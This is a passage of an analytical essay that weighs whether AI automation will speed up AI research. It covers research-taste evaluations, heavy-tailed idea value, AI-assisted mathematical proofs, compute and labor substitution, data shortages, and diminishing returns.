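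Jaffe and Sherburn tested this more directly on four of the tasks by withholding the scoring program and the data for checking progress, and telling the Researcher only that a score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

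The models' behavior without the score is encouraging for optimists. In nearly every attempt, they built their own way of measuring progress. Opus 5 often used public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Models may therefore be getting better at creating a score where none exists. But even the harder version had a fixed goal that someone else had chosen.

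The tasks also demanded little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' solutions, and none contained a component missing from the published literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, and 72% of them only combined known methods. Good taste on these tasks means choosing well among known techniques, which is valuable but is weak evidence of strategic taste. The tasks' small scale adds to the uncertainty, since leading companies run many experiments at once on thousands of chips.

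The speed of AI research depends heavily on how much experimental compute goes to problems with a clear score. Suppose half of it does, and AI makes that half 2.3 times as productive while people direct the rest as before. By the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, the company gets results that would previously have required about 1.4 times as much compute. Even perfect taste on the scorable half could only double effective compute. Raising that ceiling would require AI to choose well among problems that have no score, and the evidence on that ability is older, since the *TASTE* results date from August 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

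## Rare breakthroughs and the difficulty of new ideas

Research taste chooses among ideas, but someone has to have the ideas first. The *TasteVal* tasks demanded little originality, and many skeptics think originality is where AI will fall short. Their argument runs:

1. Most of the value of AI research comes from a few conceptual advances, such as the Transformer.
2. AI is good at small improvements and poor at conceptual advances.
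3. Automating the small improvements will therefore speed up AI progress only a little.

Nathan Lambert made a similar argument in *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 Interconnects reply to the scenario *AI 2027*. Lambert thinks agents are best at improving a single number. That makes a model a bit better, but Lambert doubts that it leads to training the first GPT-3 or to scaling up reinforcement learning until it produces a reasoning model like o1.

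The argument matters most if today's methods are not enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026 onward, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The forecasting post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* includes a slow scenario in which better reasoning and agents require further breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer.

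### How concentrated the gains have been

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They trained small models, removed one invention at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed. Most inventions reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two.

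They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the standard design for language models before it, and found that the gap widened as models grew. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching to the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain. "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to how computing power is divided between a larger model and more training data, contributed another factor of 3.7. The other inventions they counted together contributed a factor of only 2.6. Because these gains multiply, they are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total.

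The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. The total also comes to a factor of 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data or many small inventions could account for the rest.

A valuable advance also need not be conceptually original. The Chinchilla correction fixed an error in an existing recipe. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error survived for years because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. An automated researcher with enough chips might have found it by patient measurement. Even the Transformer combined existing ideas, including attention, which translation researchers had introduced about three years earlier.

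The value of ideas is very unequal outside AI too. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analyzed about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, each testing a change on some users. The gains had such a heavy-tailed distribution that the variance appeared infinite, meaning that rare, very large successes dominate. They concluded that Bing should test more ideas on fewer users each, since the biggest successes show up even in small tests. Bing could run 20% more experiments by no longer filtering out ideas beforehand.

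### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto law, in which the share of ideas worth more than *x* times the minimum value is *x*^(−*a*). A smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail. The Bing data imply an exponent between 1 and 2. With an exponent of 1.5, one idea in a thousand is worth more than 100 times the minimum.

The best of *N* ideas is typically worth about as much as the level that one idea in *N* exceeds. Setting *N* × *x*^(−*a*) equal to 1 gives *x* = *N*^(1/*a*). Ten times as many ideas therefore make the best one 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6, times as good, however many ideas there were to begin with. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail and behaves very differently:

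| Number of ideas | Typical best idea, Pareto law with exponent 1.5 (multiples of the least valuable) | Typical best idea, normal distribution (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 22 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 464 | 3.7 |

If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, going from 1,000 ideas to 10,000 improves the best one by only about 20%. The gain is larger under the heavy-tailed distribution that skeptics point to. The heavy tail is therefore a reason to automate, provided that AI draws its ideas from the same distribution as people and that someone can recognize the best idea, though either condition could fail.

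Suppose people have 100 ideas a year and AI adds 10,000, none worth more than 10. About three of the people's ideas will be worth more than that, and their best will typically be worth 22. A million more AI ideas would not change the best one. Even without that limit on value, repetition could make AI's ideas less useful. Lambert observed that copies of one model tend to propose the same solutions. If only 100 of the 10,000 ideas are really different, the best is worth about 22, compared with 464 if all of them are different.

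Now suppose AI's ideas are as good as people's, but nobody can tell which are best. A company that picks one at random gets an average idea, worth 3, whether it chooses from a hundred or a million. Testing solves this problem but takes computing power. If a company has only enough to test 100 of the 10,000 ideas and picks them at random, it does no better than if AI had proposed only 100.

The exponent also shows how extreme the skeptics' first premise is. With an exponent of 1.5, the top 1% of ideas hold about 22% of the total value, and the bottom 90% still hold more than half. For the top 1% to hold two-thirds, the exponent would have to be about 1.1. At that exponent, however, generating ten times as many ideas would make the best one about eight times as good. Searching widely helps more when value is concentrated in fewer ideas, so a heavy tail alone cannot settle the argument, which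 depends on whether AI's ideas reach the tail and whether anyone can recognize them.

### New ideas in mathematics in 2026

In May 2026 there was still little sign that AI could produce important new ideas. Clark cited a team that had used a Gemini model on around 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model produced 13 solutions, one of which the team found mildly interesting. Clark also recalled Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts in 2016. Clark saw the lack of a more impressive example in the ten years since as weak evidence against AI creativity.

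The evidence changed within months. In October, OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem must grow exponentially with its size. Many results in computer science had relied on it, so the models were contradicting accepted wisdom. They also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

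Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that such a proof would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. The mathematician Kit Yates suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that this may be mathematics' Move 37.

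It is less clear how much of the originality was Claude's. In a statement quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge describes choosing the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas already present in a simplified version of the problem, and then finding the right setting for them. After that, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that the work took months of expert guidance and that current AI could not have done it alone.

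This division of labor resembles what skeptics expect in AI research, with a person choosing the direction and AI doing the rest. But the AI's share here included steps that mathematicians had failed to make for more than 150 years. Human guidance is not always necessary, either. Anthropic produced its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

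Another reservation is that a proof may be correct without containing an idea that people can use. No human has read the whole Riemann proof, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians may extract general methods from the proof, or find that it only combines a very large number of known ones. This matters less in AI research, where a training method that works is valuable even if nobody understands why.

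Skeptics can no longer defend the claim that AI cannot have new ideas, but they can still argue that AI produces breakthrough ideas only in fields where a computer can recognize them.

### Why a training idea is harder to judge than a proof

Mathematics meets the recognition condition almost perfectly. A proof checker rejects every invalid step, so a model can try a huge number of approaches and needs only one to succeed. Checking takes little effort relative to the value of the result, and the proof remains valid when someone applies it to a larger problem.

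An idea for training language models has no such checker. Someone has to train models with and without the change, and chance variation between runs can hide a small gain or create a false one. The idea may also work only in models far larger than a team can afford to train for every proposal. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in small models, the flawed recipe that Chinchilla scaling replaced was about as efficient as the correct one. Bing's strategy of running many small tests would have missed that correction, but it might have found the Transformer. Even in small models, a modern Transformer with the later improvements was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, which would stand out among changes that improve efficiency by less than a factor of two.

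Mathematics and AI research also differ in their goals. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians have known since then what would count as resolving it. Nobody had posed the Transformer as a problem to solve before it was invented. A researcher who wants to improve language models can choose among many possible goals, and may not learn for years whether the chosen one was worthwhile.

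Eliezer Yudkowsky nevertheless regards the Riemann proof as a warning about AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Yudkowsky expects the methods behind it to work for anything that one can "definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. That is plausible for the parts of AI research with quick, reliable tests, such as making training code run faster. Williams says the ability to solve such problems might carry over to the mathematical optimization that improves AI models, or might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

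AI companies could narrow the gap by finding small experiments that reliably predict large-scale results. Research on training methods would then be more like mathematics, and AI would start to benefit from the heavy tail.

### The case for many modest gains

Other researchers reject the premise that a few breakthroughs provide most of the value. Studies of recent progress support Clark's view that AI advances mainly through scaling and repair. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

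The gains from data came largely from collecting more web pages and filtering them better. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by training models on different selections of pages and seeing which model performs best. But Patel and Han warn that larger models may benefit less from careful filtering, and that most of the datasets draw on the same stock of web pages, which will not yield improvements forever.

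A cheap model called nanochat, built by Andrej Karpathy, gives a feel for how modest gains add up. It matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, against about $43,000 in 2019, a saving of roughly 600 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough breakdown:

- cheaper hardware: 6 times
- better learning algorithms: 5 times
- tuning for the particular hardware and setup: 2.5 times
- better data: 8 times

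Each of these factors is far below 352, but their product is 600. The breakdown is a guess by an author who admits to having no experience training language models.

Much of the disagreement comes from when each study starts. Gundlach and colleagues start in 2012, so their period includes the Transformer, while the data study and the nanochat comparison start in 2019, when GPT-2 already used it. A breakthrough dominates any period that includes one, and modest gains provide most of the progress in between. Efficiency figures can also miss breakthroughs. The data study covers only the initial training on text, and Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning instead.

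Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in a passage quoted in the same post on algorithmic progress that companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times, and once in a while about 10 times. It takes roughly 13 improvements of 1.2 times to match one of 10 times, and more if they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the inventions they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, when multiplying their individual gains would have given 21.7.

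The line between a breakthrough and an accumulation of small improvements is blurry. A reader of *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. None of the many improvements behind it produced an explosion alone, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

Even if breakthroughs provide most of the progress, the skeptics' conclusion does not necessarily follow. Suppose breakthroughs provide 88% of it, as Gundlach estimates, and AI speeds up only the small improvements that provide the other 12%. If AI doubles the pace of small improvements, overall progress becomes 12% faster, which fits the skeptics' conclusion. If AI makes them arrive ten times as fast, overall progress roughly doubles. Amdahl's law does not cap the speedup here, because a company can use the next small improvement without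 waiting for the next breakthrough. The calculation assumes that small improvements remain plentiful and that the company can afford to test them all. Some kinds certainly run out, since tuning cannot make a chip run at more than 100% of its capacity.

### What each view predicts

If breakthroughs matter most, automation should bring a burst of progress as AI uses up the small improvements within reach, followed by a slowdown until someone finds a new approach. The number of agents would be a poor predictor of when that happens. If modest gains matter most, efficiency gains should keep accelerating as companies run more agents and experiments.

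The two views also make different predictions about whether important ideas will come from people or AI. OpenAI's researchers reported that Codex helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this is only weak evidence that AI has begun to have such ideas. A gain as large as the Transformer's would refute the skeptics' second premise if the idea behind it clearly came from AI. If companies ran many times more agents for a year and progress did not speed up, that would support the skeptics' conclusion.

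Whether AI timelines are short depends mainly on whether transformative AI needs another breakthrough. If current methods are enough, faster small improvements bring the date forward. Suppose instead that it needs one more, and that people alone find one every five years on average. The average wait is still five years if AI speeds up everything else, but falls to two and a half if AI doubles the rate of breakthroughs. AI could do this without having the ideas itself, by freeing researchers from routine work or running the experiments that show which of their ideas is the rare good one.

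## Computing power and data as limits on research

Small improvements and breakthroughs both need testing, and testing an idea about language models usually means training one. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for research and a typical experiment uses 100 of them for a week, so it can run 100 experiments a week. If AI gives the company ten times as many researchers, they may propose ten times as many experiments, but it can still run only 100. The company can pick the best proposals, and its researchers can design each experiment more carefully, but beyond some point another researcher adds almost nothing.

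Economists call two inputs complements when neither can easily replace the other, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If research labor and experimental compute are complements, a million AI researchers sharing today's chips would soon run out of useful work. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. According to the objection, AI researchers could make experiments more efficient for a while, but eventually the supply of chips would limit the pace of research. Progress would then slow, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

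### How AI companies use their chips

Epoch AI estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. According to press reports based on documents for investors, OpenAI spent $3 billion that year on computing for training and $1 billion on computing for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. It then estimated that the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 cost roughly $500 million, or 10% of that total.

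The other $4.5 billion, loosely labeled "experiments," also paid for generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The investor documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. Still, OpenAI does not seem unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock market filings of two much smaller Chinese companies and found that final training runs took 22.6% of the research computing budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

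These figures show that AI companies consider experiments worth a great deal of money, but not whether labor could replace them. A company might spend heavily on chips because there is no substitute, or because chips are currently the cheaper way to get the same result.

### What a hundredfold rise in labor would do

Economists often describe the trade-off between labor and compute with a production function in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant:

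research effort = (*w* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is experimental compute and *L* is research labor, both measured relative to today's amounts, so research effort today is 1. The weight *w* measures how much compute matters at present. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^*w* × *L*^(1 − *w*), the same form as Greenblatt's rule of thumb.

In an example with equal weights, compute stays at 1 and labor rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so the formula averages 1 and 1/100 and inverts the result, which raises research effort to only 1.98. If σ is 1, effort rises to the square root of 100, or 10. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, so the formula averages 1 and 10 and squares the result, which gives about 30.

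| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Labor × 1 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

When σ is below 1, adding labor can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. At a σ of 0.5, a tenfold increase in labor brings research effort most of the way to that ceiling.

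The elasticity matters much less at the uplift companies see today. A labor uplift of 2.5, Kwa's estimate for coding agents, multiplies research effort by 1.43 if σ is 0.5, by 1.58 if it is 1, and by 1.67 if it is 2. A shortage of chips is therefore a weak reason to doubt that AI speeds up research now, but a much stronger reason to doubt that the speedup will keep growing as AI does more of the work.

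Equal weights are a convenient assumption, and the ceiling is very sensitive to it. Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which in a competitive market would make *w* about 0.67. With that weight, the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45, it rises to 54.

Most published estimates of σ come from other industries. One widely cited figure for American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies that research could go at most five or six times faster with equal weights. Forethought gives several reasons to distrust this comparison. Studies of manufacturing typically cover settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research might raise the ratio by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers,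 not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganize to use whatever has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize in weeks rather than the years a factory might need.

Forethought thinks that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible and that σ for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. It based these judgments partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited labor. But it gives only a 10–40% chance that software progress could overcome compute bottlenecks and raise effective training compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

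### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method infers σ from how companies respond to prices. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and a company that can easily replace people with chips will respond by buying far more compute per employee. Halving the relative price of compute quadruples compute per employee if σ is 2, but raises it by only 41% if σ is 0.5. AI companies responded strongly, and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make labor an excellent substitute for chips.

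The second estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's flagship, and flagships have grown much larger. If a company's research compute grows tenfold while its flagship's training compute grows a hundredfold, it can run only a tenth as many experiments at that scale. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if labor could not replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor and experiments cannot substitute for each other at all.

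The two estimates lead to opposite predictions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took OpenAI's reported 2024 ratio of one dollar of research to three of training and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes, in effect, that the number of flagship-sized experiments never changed, which they admit could badly distort the second estimate. They also used training compute to explain research compute figures that they had calculated from it. That leaves little for relative prices to explain, and probably pushes the estimate toward zero.

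The ratio is doubtful. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI spent only a tenth of its research budget on final training runs. A constant error would not matter, but nobody knows whether the ratio stayed the same over the decade.

The first estimate is fragile too, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. An elasticity below 1 makes labor and compute complements rather than substitutes, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar. Their headcounts also include people who do no research, and much of their wage data comes from job postings and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

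### Experiments that could settle it

Better records might not resolve the disagreement, because companies choose their staff and their chips together, in response to many of the same pressures. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. In one, an organization would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much each researcher improves the algorithms. If those with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many improvements, skeptics would have to concede that chips are not a tight limit. Another would test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford the large runs needed to carry out the second experiment fully.

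Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the experiment. An experimenter could use AI agents in place of human researchers, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would help to estimate the weights but could hardly reveal the elasticity, σ. With equal weights, doubling labor raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, a difference few managers could detect. Increasing labor a hundredfold multiplies research effort by about 2 in the first case and 30 in the second. A company could not hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it could run a hundred times as many agents on a fixed set of chips, so the experiment with AI labor is the most promising of these proposals.

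### Improvements that pay off only at scale

A shortage of compute may limit how much a good idea helps, as well as how many ideas researchers can test. The main example is the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that its lead over the LSTM widens with scale, from 7.9 times at a modest standard of text prediction to 29 times at a higher one, and to an estimated 77 times at the training budgets of 2017. The gains from the optimizers they compared, and from a bundle of improvements made since 2017, grew almost not at all with scale.

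Most forecasts treat algorithmic progress as something that happens over time, whatever the supply of chips. But the computing power used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year in the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, so some of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas may have been a few old ideas that became more useful as computing power grew. They estimate that for models trained with very little computing power, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware would make under Moore's law.

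They illustrate the problem with a series of ever-larger models that all use the same recent design. The models' algorithmic efficiency seems to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because the design never changes. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63% figure to a world with a fixed number of chips would predict progress that wouldn't happen.

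Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's ability equals its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute of 10, raising the quality of the algorithms from 2 to 10 lifts ability from 20 to 100. Raising the quality to 1,000 adds nothing until training compute also grows. In this case, automated researchers would soon use up the gains available on existing hardware.

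They reply to Gundlach's group that developers found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to do large runs. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work better in small runs, as some university laboratories already do. Nobody has shown how much they would find. Patel and Han found that better data made training small models 12 times as efficient. This is encouraging because it shows large gains at small scale, and Gundlach's group did not run experiments on data.

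Small experiments can also miss such gains, as they would have missed the Chinchilla correction. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A company that screened ideas on small models would discard those methods.

### Getting more out of the same chips

Optimists respond that experiments vary greatly in how much computing power they use and how much researchers learn from them. In *TasteVal*, the best model learned as much from one hour of chip time as the best expert attempt did from 2.3 hours. Abundant labor could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

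- Suppose 90% of experiments fail, and an agent watching each run can recognize a failure a quarter of the way through. The average experiment then uses 32.5% of the computing power it did before, so the company can run about 3.1 times as many.
- Suppose bugs ruin runs that take up 20% of the company's chip time. Catching them all beforehand would allow 1.25 times as many useful experiments.
- Suppose engineers make the experimental code twice as fast. That doubles the number of experiments again.

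Together these savings would allow about 7.7 times as many experiments. The percentages are invented, but research does waste computing power. Denain and Wu note that it uses chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Even for final runs, they assume that chips deliver only 15% to 35% of their theoretical peak.

All three kinds of savings have limits, however. An agent cannot stop a failed experiment before it starts, and code cannot use more than 100% of a chip. The savings would speed up research a lot at first and then stop growing, so they are more useful for bringing a milestone forward by some months than for sustaining an acceleration.

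Running smaller experiments has no such obvious limit. Testing an idea on a model a hundredth of the size allows roughly a hundred times as many tests, provided the result still holds at full size. Forethought adds that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips.

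Skeptics reply that only experiments close to the size of the flagship model matter, and that the number of those does not grow. Forethought thinks this argument would also rule out progress that has already happened. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier, yet algorithmic progress continued.

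This is a good argument against the strict version of the objection, in which the number of flagship-sized experiments determines how fast research goes. It is weaker against Gundlach's version, because training runs were growing while progress continued, and that growth may have produced much of the measured progress. The past decade therefore cannot show what would happen if the number of researchers increased enormously while training runs stayed the same size.

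Some ways of improving AI also need few large experiments. For example, developers can write better software around an existing model or give it better tools. Forethought argues that a compute bottleneck would have to block every such way to hold back progress, since companies will choose whichever one makes the best use of plentiful labor.

### AI researchers need chips too

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on the company's chips, and every chip that runs an agent is unavailable for experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model family, reports that the share of the company's research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI doesn't disclose the share, but it must have been below 1% at the start.

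The production function gives a rough estimate of how much research effort is lost when agents use chips that would otherwise run experiments. Suppose a company uses half of its experimental compute to run agents and gets 100 times as much research labor. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, research effort rises 7-fold, compared with 10-fold if the agents had needed no chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't rise, because the loss of experiments cancels the gain in labor. A sensible company would give the agents far fewer chips in that case. If they took only a tenth of the chips and still provided 100 times the labor, effort would rise by a factor of 1.8.

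More spending on agents may also bring little benefit. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated labor cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. This evidence comes from one optimization task and from agents that are already several months old.

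The supply of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing at $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's total spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the computing used to serve customers, so computing for experiments may be growing at a different rate.

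The objection is weaker for forecasts of the next few years because budgets are growing, and a company that adds chips along with labor is not limited to a fixed amount of compute. But if σ is well below 1 and AI labor is already plentiful, research effort grows only as fast as experimental compute. AI would then give research a one-time boost, after which its pace would depend on how quickly companies could buy chips, as it would have without automation.

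### Whether research skills need scarce data

Data could hold back automated research much as chips could. AI learns research skills from examples, and if good examples are scarce, adding agents and chips will not make up for the shortage. Transformer described both sides of this dispute in July 2026.

Optimists expect AI research to be the easiest stage to supply with data, partly because models can generate their own training data for verifiable tasks. A model can write many mathematics problems, keep those with verified answers, and train on them. They also expect better learning methods to reduce the need for data, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's driverless cars needed.

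Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI who wrote *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that this covers what researchers do. Designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters are skills that people learn through experience. Much of that experience is unrecorded, and some of the data would have to come from studies that nobody has run yet.

Producing the missing data would take time. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Even then, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt to train on the recordings would probably fail, and they would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed expects many small delays like these to add several years to an AI takeoff.

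Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, already sees a shortage of experts. The company builds training environments for leading AI companies. Some of these environments teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. Building them takes experts in attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". McIntyre says that scaling up too fast produces "slop". Recordings of experts at work would not easily make up for the shortage, since they are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

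Davidson answers that "the market economy will find a way". AI companies' spending on outside data has grown within two years to billions of dollars a year, but they spend tens of billions on computing. If data became the tightest limit, companies would have a strong incentive to move money from chips to data until that changed.

Money can draw experts away from other work and pay for better tools. It helps less when supply cannot grow quickly, because training a new expert takes years and feedback on big research decisions is slow. Davidson's claim is therefore most convincing for verifiable tasks.

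Reed's hardest examples, such as making chips or running a company for decades, lie outside software research. In software research, AI companies can learn from their own staff's work, and progress on tests like *TasteVal* suggests that models can become good at choosing experiments on well-defined problems without much new expert data. Data shortages are therefore more likely to slow the last parts of automated research, which are the hardest to verify, than to prevent a speedup from starting.

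Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish between the text that models first learn from and the data used in later training. Filtering the initial text seems to give a one-time gain. The supply of later training data may be easier to expand, and AI could help produce it, for example by designing training environments. That would relieve the shortage of experts, but it would use more computing power and leave fewer chips for experiments. Transformer reports that, by some guesses, generating data already takes around 20% of AI companies' compute.

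## Diminishing returns and the strength of the feedback loop

Even if a company has enough chips and data, good ideas could become scarcer as it uses up the easy ones. Automation counteracts this, because each improvement to AI also improves the AI that does research. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger, and economists have a standard equation for comparing them.

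### Why ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

*Ȧ* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

In a 2026 paper for Forethought, Toby Ord sets out what the symbols mean:

- *A* is the level of technology. In models of AI research it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency.
- *Ȧ* is how fast *A* rises, in other words the flow of new improvements.
- *L* is the amount of research labor, and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher.
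- *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast.
- *β*, which is above 0, sets how much harder new ideas become to find as *A* rises.

The effect of *β* is easiest to see when *λ* and *β* are both 1. The equation then reduces to *Ȧ* = *δ* × *L*, so a staff of fixed size adds the same amount of efficiency every year. If efficiency goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, it goes to 3 in the second and 4 in the third, so its annual growth rate falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the company has to double its staff every year.

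For other values of *λ* and *β*, the steady growth rate of efficiency equals the growth rate of research effort times *λ*/*β*, the return to research. With a return of 2, doubling the effort eventually quadruples efficiency, while with a return of 0.5 it eventually raises efficiency by 41%.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists compared research effort with results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found, according to Cunningham and colleagues, that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors required ever more research effort. Skeptics expect the same of AI. The finding implies that a burst of extra effort produces only a temporary burst of growth. Progress can still continue, since these industries kept improving for decades by adding researchers.

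Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies this to a laboratory that AI has already sped up. If AI doubles the pace of discovery, the company uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so its research effort has to grow twice as fast to hold the new pace. If staff and chips together triple the effort each year, holding a doubled pace takes a ninefold rise each year, so AI has to supply another factor of three every year. Cotra estimates that a labor uplift of about 4 to 9 times would have doubled Anthropic's overall pace of progress at first, but that sustaining the doubled pace for several months now takes an uplift of perhaps 10 times.

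### Adding AI to the equation

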